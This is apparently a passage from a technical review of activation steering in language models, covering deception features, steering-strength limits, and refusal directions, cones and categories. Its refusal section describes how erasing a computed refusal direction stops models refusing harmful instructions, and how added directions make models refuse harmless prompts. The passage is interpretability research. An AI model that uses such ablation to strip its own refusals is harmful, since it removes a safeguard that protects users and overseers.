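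Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They compared each direction's average use under honest prompts with its average use under deceptive prompts. In Llama, the honest and deceptive patterns diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the honest and neutral patterns stayed close, with cosine similarities above 0.95.

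Some dictionary directions responded almost entirely to one kind of prompt. At layer 16, for example, one of the two most sensitive directions was active almost only with the honest prompt, while at layer 32 one was active mainly with the deceptive prompt. These are different directions, because each layer has its own autoencoder with its own dictionary. A direction's activation also cannot be negative in the type of autoencoder Long and colleagues describe, although they describe the pattern as features flipping sign. The results show that deceptive instructions change which features are active, not that any feature direction reverses. Long and colleagues did not test whether changing these features would make the model answer honestly.

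Even a plain question can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared statements on their own with statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost orthogonal. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. But without the closing "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. The cue to answer therefore seems to matter more than the question, perhaps because the model then computes its reply at the last token.

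For each statement, *How Context Shapes Truth* takes the difference between a model's activations just before it gives a true reply and just before it gives a false one. It then measures the angle by which adding a relevant passage to the prompt rotates this difference.

In all four models, the average angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply towards the middle of the network. It was lowest near layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. After that it stayed level or rose, depending on the passages. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the angle for contradictory passages kept rising in the later layers.

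These angles keep their sign, so an angle above 90 degrees would show that context had partly reversed the direction. The average angle can hide such reversals. If the angle were 60 degrees for half of the statements and 120 for the other half, the average would be 90, the same as if context made every pair of directions orthogonal. Telling these cases apart requires the spread of angles across statements at each layer.

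## How far a direction can be extended before the text degrades

As the steering strength α grows, the intended behaviour typically appears and levels off, and then the text breaks down into repetition, even if the steering vector has the right direction and sign. Pan and colleagues mention such a limit for their safety directions but do not measure it. The text breaks down partly because the architecture rescales activations before using them.

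### What normalization does to a long vector

Because Llama and Qwen models normalize each activation before a block reads it, the block responds to the activation's direction and not to its length. Suppose that an activation h has length r and that v is a unit vector orthogonal to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, h + αv has length √(r² + α²). Scaled to length 1, it becomes

(h + αv) / √(r² + α²) = [r / √(r² + α²)] (h/r) + [α / √(r² + α²)] v

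The first bracket shows how much of the original content remains, and the second how much of v the block receives.

| α | Original content | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1r | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.25r | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.5r | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| r | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2r | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4r | 0.24 | 0.97 |

While α is below about a quarter of r, the amount of v the block receives grows almost in proportion to α, and little of the original content is lost. Raising α from 2r to 4r increases the amount of v by only 0.08, while the original content falls by nearly half. If v points partly against h, the sum is at first shorter than h, and the same α turns the activation further than the table indicates. In every case, v makes up most of the sum once α is large enough.

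*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) follows this effect through to the model's output. It writes the final activation as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything the later layers add in response to the steering. Those layers read only normalized activations, so R(α) stays bounded while αv keeps growing. As α grows, the result of the last normalization therefore approaches the normalized v, and the scores of all possible next words approach the product of that vector with the word vectors. In that limit the prompt has no influence on the output, so the model repeats the same few words.

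This result describes what happens as α goes to infinity, but it does not give the strength at which a real model's text starts to degrade.

### Why most words become more likely and then less likely

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied moderate strengths, using a much simpler model. Each word belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains words from a single concept. A word has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. The model gives each context a freely chosen vector and multiplies it by the word vectors, with no layers or normalization in between. It has learned the training probabilities perfectly. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they make the effect of α easy to calculate. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions about contexts and concepts are unrealistic.

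The steering vector is a difference in means between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the first kind of context minus its average log-probability after the second kind. Steering then changes the probability p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The slope of log p_α(z) as α increases is M(z) minus the current average of M, with each word weighted by its steered probability. That average rises with α, because steering shifts probability towards words with a high M. A word therefore gains probability as long as its M is above the average, and loses it once the average has overtaken it.

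For example, suppose "ecstatic" has a probability of 1 percent and an M of 2, "happy" has 19 percent and an M of 1, and all other words together have 80 percent and an M of −1.

| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

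The probability of "happy" peaks at a steering strength of about α = 1.7, and the word then gives way to "ecstatic", even though both express joy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that every word's probability has a single peak, except for the words with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest, whose probability keeps falling. Words of the target concept peak later than other words.

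The total probability of the target concept still rises throughout, along an S-shaped curve. In the example it is 20 percent at α = 0, 67 percent at α = 1 and almost 100 percent at α = 4. This probability keeps rising with stronger steering even though the text would already be useless at α = 6, where the model effectively has one word left to choose from. This happens even though nothing in this model normalizes the activations.

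Small amounts of steering harm the model's predictions comparatively little. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, for a perfectly trained model, the increase in cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, grows with the square of α near zero, because cross-entropy is lowest without steering. In the example, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in probability for the two joy words, from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points, but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy. This is why there can be a range of strengths in which steering works well and does little harm to the model's predictions.

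### How the response differs between layers

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and twelve concepts, including evil, lying and sycophancy. For each concept, they averaged activations separately over 500 texts that expressed it and 500 that did not, then added the difference between the two averages at every position of a prompt.

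One test traced the probabilities of the eight most likely next words at steering strength α = 200 back to α = 0. When a middle layer was steered, the probabilities of most of these words rose and then fell, as the theorem predicts, while a few rose throughout. The words were usually related to the concept. Late layers gave similar results. Early layers also produced rises and falls, but the words were less often related to the concept. The test covers only words that end up near the top, so it gives little evidence about the rest of the vocabulary.

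A second language model judged whether the concept appeared in 32 continuations of each of twelve prompts. The resulting curves for the concept's overall presence were usually S-shaped for middle and late layers and more erratic for early layers. They were also less clean for lying than for joy.

The limit at large α may explain why steering at early layers does worse. Once v dominates the final activation, the output depends on how v lines up with the word vectors. A concept's direction may turn a long way between an early layer and the last one, so there is no particular reason to expect an early vector to line up with the right words. Consistent with this, the most likely words at large α generally had extreme values of M only when steering was applied at the final layer, where the real computation most resembles the single multiplication in the theory.

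For the lying vector, the winning words included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are related to lying but are not lies themselves. The judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. This is a problem for safety-related features because a vector can score well on "lying" at a strength where the model no longer makes false statements, or no longer makes statements of any kind.

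An irregular response to the steering strength α can also come from the judge rather than the steered model. In Gemma 3 1B, the measured presence of "evil" rose, dipped and rose again as α increased. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that much of the first rise occurred because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction largely removed that rise.

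Measures of general performance were more consistent. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large values, as expected once the output stops depending on the prompt.

### Strength relative to a layer's typical activation

These values of α scale the original steering vector, so they are hard to compare between layers. Where activations have length 20, adding a vector of length 20 leaves 71 percent of the original content, as measured in the table above, but where they have length 200, it leaves 99.5 percent.

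Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference in *From Stories to Features*, the largest test so far of steering strength on safety-related concepts. They wrote short descriptions of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (exploiting a scoring rule without doing the task). Two language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and the feature vector was the difference in means between the two sets. Vectors from separate halves of the stories had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994, so estimation error was small.

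At layer l, Scherbakov and colleagues added

α n̄ₗ v̂ₗ

to the activation of every token the model generated. Here v̂ₗ is the feature vector scaled to length 1, and n̄ₗ is the average length of that layer's activations on unsteered answers. They tried α = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 at each layer in the middle third of three chat models. For the opposite concept they used −v̂ₗ with the same strengths, and judged the answers by whether they expressed that opposite. The steering test covered 1,035 pairs, with 24 neutral prompts for each.

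A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the intended concept (c), stayed on the topic of the prompt (i) and read fluently (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that expresses the concept perfectly but is gibberish thus scores nothing, and ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. The table shows the best average score over both directions, and the share of answers at α = 0.5 in which more than 30 percent of the three-word sequences were repeats.

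| Model | Best average score | Repetitive answers with v | Repetitive answers with −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.24 | 16.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.27 | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.18 | 0.6% | 1.9% |

Steering worked across a broad band of middle layers. As α increased, the answers expressed the concept more strongly but became less relevant and less fluent. For Qwen steered towards the opposite concept, the improvement over unsteered answers was largest at α = 0.25 and smaller at 0.5. In the other two models, the improvement was still growing at 0.5 in both directions, so the experiment did not reach their limits. An average score of about 1.2 can also hide a lot of variation, since four in five answers could score 1.5 and the rest 0.

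These results show that normalization alone cannot explain the degraded text. At α = 0.5, an orthogonal vector leaves 89 percent of the original content in both models, yet steering with −v made nearly half of Qwen's answers repetitive, compared with one in fifty of Gemma's. Part of the difference may arise during generation. Steering affects every new token, and each token becomes context for the next, so a small preference for certain words can grow as the answer continues.

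Another possibility is that α = 0.5 is a larger disturbance than it looks. Much of an activation's length can come from components that hardly vary between texts. Suppose activations have length 100, but their projections onto v̂ range only from −5 to 5. Even α = 0.1 would then add 10, enough to move the lowest projection to the top of the range. Bajwa and Poesio's scale would show this because it measures strength against the gap between the two averages. Scherbakov and colleagues, however, scaled each vector to length 1, which removed that information.

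Steering along −v did more damage than steering along v. In many of the pairs, v points towards the desirable concept, and a chat model's ordinary answers probably lie closer to that end. If leaving the usual range along v were the only cause of repetition, steering towards the desirable end should do more damage, because the model starts nearer to that edge. The models may have been trained less on writing fluently as, for example, a deceptive or hateful assistant. If so, distance along a single direction is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an activation is.

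### Why one vector helps some inputs and harms others

The response to a given steering strength also varies between inputs, and the simplest explanation is fully linear. Suppose a behaviour appears once a linear reading of the activation reaches 6, and each unit of strength adds 2 to the reading. An input that starts at 5 needs a strength of 0.5, and one that starts at 1 needs 2.5. At strength 1, the vector produces the behaviour on the first input but not the second, even though it raises both readings by 2.

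A steering vector can make a behaviour more likely on most inputs but less likely on others, which Braun calls anti-steerable. A linear account that is the same for all inputs cannot explain this. For each of the 36 behaviour datasets, Braun recorded pairs of activations at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each pair used the same question, followed in one case by the answer that matched the behaviour and in the other by the answer that did not. The steering vector s is the average of the differences Δᵢ over 250 pairs. Braun then added s to activations on 500 new questions and measured the change in the log-odds of the matching answer.

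Datasets whose individual differences had higher cosine similarity to their average showed larger steering effects and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the six datasets that were hardest to steer, some individual differences were orthogonal to the average. The vectors for easily steered behaviours also needed fewer examples to settle, as one would expect when the examples agree.

A short calculation shows how a vector can work on average and backfire on particular inputs. Suppose that input i responds along its own difference Δᵢ, so that adding s changes its reading by s·Δᵢ. The average of these changes is

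(1/n) Σ s·Δᵢ = s·s = ‖s‖²

which cannot be negative. With the three differences (4, 3), (4, −3) and (−2, 0), the average is s = (2, 0), and the changes are 8, 8 and −4. Steering helps two inputs, harms the third and still has a positive average effect of 4. The average says nothing about how many inputs are on the losing side.

Some agreement with s is also guaranteed on the training pairs, because s is the average of their differences. Even 250 mutually orthogonal differences of equal length would each have a cosine of 1/√250, or 0.06, with their average. Braun's use of separate test questions is therefore important.

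Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Low agreement alone does not establish this, because the two members of each pair also differ in their answer token, such as "A" and "B". Suppose b is a constant behaviour vector, t is a vector for the letters, and the difference is b + t in half of the pairs and b − t in the rest. The letters cancel in the average, so s = b. If t is orthogonal to b and twice as long, each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with s, although the behaviour has exactly the same direction in every pair.

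Braun also compared seven training prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a final answer. For a given behaviour, the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Better training prompts alone are therefore unlikely to help with a behaviour that is hard to steer.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

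*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. It still treats every concept as a straight direction, but drops the assumption that independent concepts have orthogonal directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap.

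If r is an activation and r_c is another that leads to a fluent answer expressing the target concept, the axis of the cylinder is r_c − r. On this hypothesis, the axis is a sum of contributions from many concepts, and the parts of those contributions perpendicular to the axis must cancel. For example, if the target concept contributes (3, 2) and another concept contributes (1, −2), the axis is (4, 0), and the perpendicular parts, 2 and −2, cancel.

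An actual steering vector comes from many examples and will usually point slightly away from this axis. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) both have a cosine of 0.97 with the axis, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the other one. Gao and colleagues would therefore expect the first to bring out the target concept sooner. In a space with more dimensions, the possible deviations from the axis form a disc, which they call the "normal plane". They use the term "sensitive sectors" for the slices of the disc that favour the target concept.

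An experimenter who knows only the axis does not know the sectors. Contributions of (3, −2) and (1, 2) would also add up to (4, 0), but (4, −1) would then be the better steering vector. On this account, the experimenter can measure the size of a deviation but cannot predict whether it helps from the axis and the steering vector alone.

Gao and colleagues' formal definition of a sector can classify the same deviation as both sensitive and not sensitive. They write the deviation as a weighted sum of the concepts' perpendicular parts and call it sensitive if the target's weight exceeds the sum of the other weights. But the perpendicular parts add up to zero, so adding the same number to every weight leaves the deviation unchanged. For example, if the perpendicular parts are (2, 0) for the target and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for two other concepts, the deviation (1, 0) is sensitive with weights 0.5,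 0 and 0 but not with weights 1.5, 1 and 1. The model receives only the vector, so its response cannot depend on the choice of weights. The experiments therefore have to establish the sectors independently of this definition.

Gao and colleagues optimized steering vectors for single inputs, capping each vector's length at between 0.1 and 2 times that of the input's difference vector. They used the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane, then tested points all around the axis. Some slices consistently made the target answer more probable and others made it less probable, and their positions changed little along the axis. The researchers chose the cylindrical coordinates, so the evidence for the hypothesis is the stable pattern of slices, not the cylinder.

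The larger experiments used 100 concepts and two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In the first of these experiments, Gao and colleagues split each steering vector into a part along the input's axis and a perpendicular part, then shrank the perpendicular part in steps. When they kept more of it, the concept appeared at a lower steering strength, but the text also broke down at a lower strength. The text was most stable when they removed the perpendicular part completely.

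Gao and colleagues attribute both effects to the plane. But a vector is longer with its perpendicular part than without it. If its cosine with the axis is 0.5, removing that part halves its length. The extra length could explain some of the earlier breakdown, and comparing vectors of equal total length would show how much.

A second experiment tested a formula in which steerability is proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis and both exponents are positive. For Gemma at layer 9, the best correlation with the data had a single clear peak as m + n varied, as Gao and colleagues predicted. Under the formula, however, a vector exactly on the axis has no effect, because sin 0 = 0, yet the same paper elsewhere describes such a vector as ideal. The formula can at best describe vectors that are well away from the axis.

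In the third experiment, which bears most directly on variation between inputs, Gao and colleagues took pairs of inputs and compared the similarity of their difference vectors with the gap between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034 and not statistically significant. Similar difference vectors therefore did not imply similar responses to steering, as one would expect if the sectors are unpredictable. However, the linear threshold example predicts much the same result, because inputs can start at different distances from the target even when the direction to it is identical, and cosine similarity does not measure distance.

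This null result does not contradict Braun, because Braun predicts how well a vector works on a whole dataset, while Gao and colleagues try to predict its effect on single inputs. In conference slides for the paper, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) makes the same distinction, describing steering as reliable in aggregate but not for a single sample.

### Whether the limit counts against linearity

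The limit on how far a direction can be extended has two interpretations. One is that the direction is linear over the range of projections found when the model reads ordinary text, and failures beyond that range are as unsurprising as a fitted line failing far from its data. The other is that the limit refutes the intervention form of the linear representation hypothesis, under which adding a suitable vector changes one concept without changing unrelated ones.

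The existence of a limit does not favour the second reading. In the derivation by Park and colleagues, the added vector enters after the last normalization, and the log-odds of two words grow in proportion to α without limit. Any vector added earlier must pass through that normalization, which caps the log-odds for good, bad and random feature directions alike. Since the cap applies to every feature in such a model, it is not evidence about refusal or deception in particular.

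Failures at moderate strength are more informative, and the best example is Braun's anti-steerable inputs, which steering pushed the wrong way. The experiment used a strength of 1, which by construction moves the average activation for the non-matching answer exactly to the average for the matching one. The test is imperfect because the vector came from activations at the answer token, while the steered model had not answered yet. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that, within the natural range of activations, a single vector has the same effect on every input.

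In a decisive experiment, the experimenter would first record the projections of a large body of ordinary text onto a feature direction, separately for each layer, then steer in small steps within, say, the central 98 percent of that range and measure the log-odds of the behaviour for each input. If the response is nearly a straight line, has a similar slope for all inputs and bends only outside the range, the first reading is right. If the slopes differ in sign between inputs even for very small steps, the direction that produces the behaviour depends on the input. If the response for each input is steady at first but bends well inside the range, the feature may be curved, and steering along the curve should then work better than steering along the line.

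The experiment also needs a control using random vectors of the same length as the feature vector. If they degrade the text at the same strength as the feature vector, the damage comes from the size of the disturbance and has little to do with how the model represents the feature. If the text stays coherent at much higher strengths with random vectors, the damage comes from something specific to the feature direction, such as its overlap with other concepts or the concentration of probability on a few words.

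Evaluations of safety-related features need to measure more than the presence of related words. A judge that accepts "thieves" as evidence of lying would report a smooth response to steering far beyond the strength at which the model stops making claims. To test whether steering changes only the intended behaviour, an evaluation could measure, at the same strength, whether the model's statements are false and whether it answers unrelated questions as before.

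## Refusal as one direction, several directions or a cone

The experiments on steering strength used one vector for each feature. Refusal is the best-studied test of whether one vector is enough. The evidence suggests one answer for whether a model refuses and another for how it refuses.

### The claim of a single direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions. They then chose one of these vectors as the refusal direction for the whole model.

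They tested it with ablation and steering. Erasing the direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, which suggests the direction is necessary for refusal. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions, which suggests it is sufficient. Both interventions changed the behaviour in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues took this as causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide, and concluded that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal.

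The experiment shows only that one fixed vector overlaps enough with whatever later layers rely on. The difference in means could still point in different directions at different layers.

It also doesn't show that the direction is unique. Suppose activations have two coordinates and a model refuses whenever their sum, the refusal score, is at least 5. A harmful prompt at (3, 3) scores 6, and a harmless one at (1, 1) scores 2. The table shows how these scores change when an experimenter adds four units of a direction to the harmless prompt or erases the direction from the harmful one.

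| Direction | Harmless prompt after adding | Harmful prompt after erasing | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 3 | both |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 7.6 | 0.12 | both |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 3 | both |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 2.8 | 5.88 | neither |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | −3.6 | 0.12 | erasing only |

Two perpendicular directions and one between them are each "necessary and sufficient" in this sense, so an experimenter who tested only one might have concluded that it was the only refusal direction.

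### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for additional refusal directions. By their definition, adding more of a refusal direction must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and erasing it must change the answers to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones. They searched for vectors with these effects by numerical optimization instead of computing them from average activations.

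They also searched for whole sets of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every non-negative combination of some perpendicular basis vectors b₁ to bₙ, apart from the zero vector:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane, including its edges. It contains the first three directions in the table but not the last two. The fourth row shows why the coefficients can't be negative. The part along b₁ raises the refusal score and the part along −b₂ lowers it, so the two effects mostly cancel.

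A cone is therefore smaller than the subspace its basis vectors span, and it does not contain the opposite of any of its members. This is consistent with the linear picture, since a single refusal direction r is already a one-dimensional cone. Adding r promotes refusal and adding −r discourages it, although erasing r is the same as erasing −r.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 vectors from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these vectors had only a weak effect, so the claim that every direction in a cone mediates refusal is only approximately true for the larger cones. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model,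 against 1,536 in the smallest) can hold more distinct directions.

These results contradict the claim that there is only one refusal direction, but they are consistent with linearity, because each direction in a cone can be added or erased like any other. They also do not show whether the decision to refuse depends on more than one number. In the example, the decision depends only on the sum of the coordinates, yet the directions that pass both tests fill a cone.

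A single score would also explain why the cones can have only so many dimensions. If five perpendicular directions each contribute 1.2 to a score of 6, erasing any one of them leaves 4.8, just below the threshold of 5. If six directions each contribute 1, erasing one leaves 5, so the model still refuses. The basis vectors should fail before the directions between them, as the table also suggests, and Wollschläger and colleagues observe that they tend to degrade first.

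The search may have favoured directions with a common effect. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all the vectors to reproduce the same target answers, which they had generated using the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

If the basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, it is tempting to treat them as independent causes of refusal. At a single layer they do not interfere. When r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, erasing v from an activation h leaves its projection onto r unchanged:

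r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h − (v·h)(r·v) = r·h

Later layers can still connect the two directions. Suppose the next layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first. The harmful prompt at (3, 3) then moves to (4.5, 3). If an experimenter erases the second coordinate before this layer, the prompt starts at (3, 0) and stays there. Its projection onto the first direction is then 3 instead of 4.5, although the experimenter changed only the second coordinate.

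Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the last token's activation on 128 harmful prompts. Erasing either direction lowered the other's cosine similarity with the activations in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Write hₗ for the activation at layer l in a normal run and hₗ⁽⁻ᵛ⁾ for the activation in a run with v erased. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of them,

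cos(hₗ, r) = cos(hₗ⁽⁻ᵛ⁾, r) and cos(hₗ, v) = cos(hₗ⁽⁻ʳ⁾, v)

The equalities hold only approximately in practice. Wollschläger and colleagues added the squared differences between the two sides to the loss that their search minimized. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that met both refusal conditions, and it and the difference-in-means direction hardly affected each other. In a number of models, they then found several more directions, each independent of the earlier ones. The later directions had weaker effects, but all had stronger effects than random vectors.

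Wollschläger and colleagues also found that the effects of several independent directions accumulated when they combined them, but combining difference-in-means directions from different layers had no more effect than using one. This suggests that the difference-in-means directions are versions of a single component at different layers, even if they are not parallel.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because it measures how strongly activations express each direction and not how later layers use it. If later layers in the example copied both coordinates without mixing them, erasing one would leave the projection onto the other unchanged all the way to the output, where a single sum would still decide whether the model refuses. (The cosine would change in two dimensions, because erasing a coordinate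 shortens the activation, but this matters much less when a direction holds only a small part of a long activation.) The accumulation of effects is also consistent with a single sum. The results are good evidence for several separate contributions to refusal, which may or may not feed into one decision.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven categories of prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Most involve harmful or inappropriate content, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Others contain prompts that ask for something the model cannot do, treat it as a person, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. For each category, they computed a difference in means between 32 prompts that a model should not simply comply with and 32 ordinary ones.

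In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' directions ranged from −0.06, for incomplete requests and prompts from XSTest (a benchmark for mistaken refusals), to 0.92, for hate speech and help with crimes. Directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of about 0.96 or more, so sampling error explains little of the difference between categories. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and information.

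Different subject matter is another possible explanation. Joad and colleagues found that the categories overlapped heavily in subject, and politics and law appeared in all eleven. They also used a language model to rewrite prompts, keeping the subject but changing the likely reason for refusal. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and steered with the resulting direction, 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's abilities or nature, compared with 6 before. Two of the six kinds of rewriting did not shift the reason, so this control only partly succeeded.

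#### A direction for the refusal itself

A difference in means between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones mixes the harmfulness of the prompt with the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues also computed directions that hold harmfulness fixed, by comparing refused prompts with answered ones separately for harmless and harmful prompts.

If harmfulness added a vector a to the activation and refusal added a vector c, whatever the prompt, the usual contrast would give a + c. Both new contrasts would give c, so their cosine would be 1. The measured cosine was 0.28. Noise cannot explain most of this gap. Repeated estimates of the same contrast had an average cosine of 0.77 for one contrast and 0.86 for the other. By the formula for independent errors, that much noise would lower a true cosine of 1 only to about 0.81. The contrast among harmless prompts was also nearly perpendicular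 to the usual refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.10.

This is stronger evidence against a single direction than the existence of a cone, because it comes from activations that prompts produce on their own. An optimized vector might have its effect without matching anything the model normally represents. But the harmless prompts a model refuses may be unusual in other ways, which could also explain the result, since the contrast would include those differences along with the refusal.

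#### One trade-off from different directions

The directions had much more similar effects when Joad and colleagues used them for steering. Adding any of the eleven to the activations of Gemma, Llama 3 8B or Qwen 7B generally made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. At the highest strength used on Gemma, the model refused nearly every time, whichever direction they added.

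That agreement alone means little, because any direction that promotes refusal will give the same result once the model refuses everything. Results at lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 60, the seven directions in the safety cluster made Gemma refuse 96 to 100 percent of the harmless prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47 to 71 percent.

The directions may differ only in the strength needed to produce the same effect. Gemma refused 98 percent of harmful prompts and 66 percent of harmless ones when the direction for help with crimes was applied at a strength of 30. With the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person, the rates were almost the same, 100 and 66 percent, at a strength of 60. This pattern is expected if refusal depends on a single score measured along one direction, because applying a direction further from that one raises the score less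 per unit of strength. This is weak evidence, though, because refusal of harmful prompts was close to its maximum in both cases.

The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. In Gemma, all 25 refusals under the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person cited the model's abilities or nature, and 76 percent of those under the direction for incomplete requests said the request was unclear. Most refusals under the safety directions mentioned harm or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama. One number cannot determine both whether a model refuses and which of several reasons it gives, so these results suggest that how a model refuses depends on more than one dimension.

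#### Shared and specific latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each category, they ranked the autoencoders' dictionary directions, which they call latents, by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They describe a core of latents shared by all categories and a longer tail of latents specific to one or a few.

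Weighted sums of the same latents can point in quite different directions. If two latents are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one category might combine them as (3, 1) and another as (1, 3), and the cosine between these sums is 0.6. Both sums lie in the cone spanned by the two latents, so categories can share latents and have a common effect even when the cosines between their directions are low. For each prompt, Joad and colleagues rebuilt a direction from the top-ranked latents and compared it with the difference-in-means direction for the prompt's category. The average cosine ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 across categories.

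The size of the shared core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each of eleven categories and report that all eleven lists share 878 latents at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31. These figures contradict their own pairwise counts, in which some pairs of categories share only 787 latents at layer 9, 767 at layer 20 and 731 at layer 31. The overlap of all eleven lists cannot exceed the smallest overlap between any two.

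Even 731 is far above the 61 latents that two random lists would share on average. But the lists may be too long to be informative. The layer 20 autoencoder uses only about 91 latents per activation, and each category had 47 to 128 prompts available, so many of the 1,000 latents may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. If latents tie at zero, the software may fill every list with the same latents.

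Shorter lists of latents give better evidence. Steering with the average of the top ten latents produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts, while random latents had much weaker effects. The shared latents may still lack a single meaning. A language model labelled one of them as harmful public communication when given examples from all the datasets, but as a request for an unsupported medium when given only requests beyond the model's abilities.

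### Refusal components at layers 9, 20 and 31

The role of a refusal component can also change with depth. Khindkar and Povarova (*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt that Gemma 2 9B refuses: requests for harmful content and questions about its own hidden instructions. At layer 20, they trained two linear classifiers, one to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and one to separate questions about the model from ordinary questions. The classifiers' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.25.

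They also computed the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests. Its cosine similarity was 0.68 with the first classifier's vector and 0.24 with the second's, and they infer from this that the original refusal direction is a mixture of components. The first value is poor evidence for this, because a classifier and a difference in means can give different directions even for a single feature. That value is also based on ten prompts of each kind in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where many different classifiers would separate the groups perfectly.

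Khindkar and Povarova's interventions are better evidence that the components have different roles. They removed the autoencoder latents associated with each component at three of the model's 42 layers and had a second language model rate the answers.

| Layer | Harmful-content component | Self-reference component |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | almost no effect | some effect on questions about the model |
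| 20 | affects mainly refusals of harmful requests | small effect on questions about the model |
| 31 | affects refusals of both kinds | small effect on questions about the model |

At layer 9, the latents for the harmful-content component responded mostly to procedures, such as step-by-step guides, but at layer 31 they responded to the language of refusal, such as apologies and warnings. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 20 distinguishes the two kinds of request, while layer 31 helps produce the wording common to both kinds of refusal. Removing the latents at layer 31 changed some refusals from first-person statements to general warnings.

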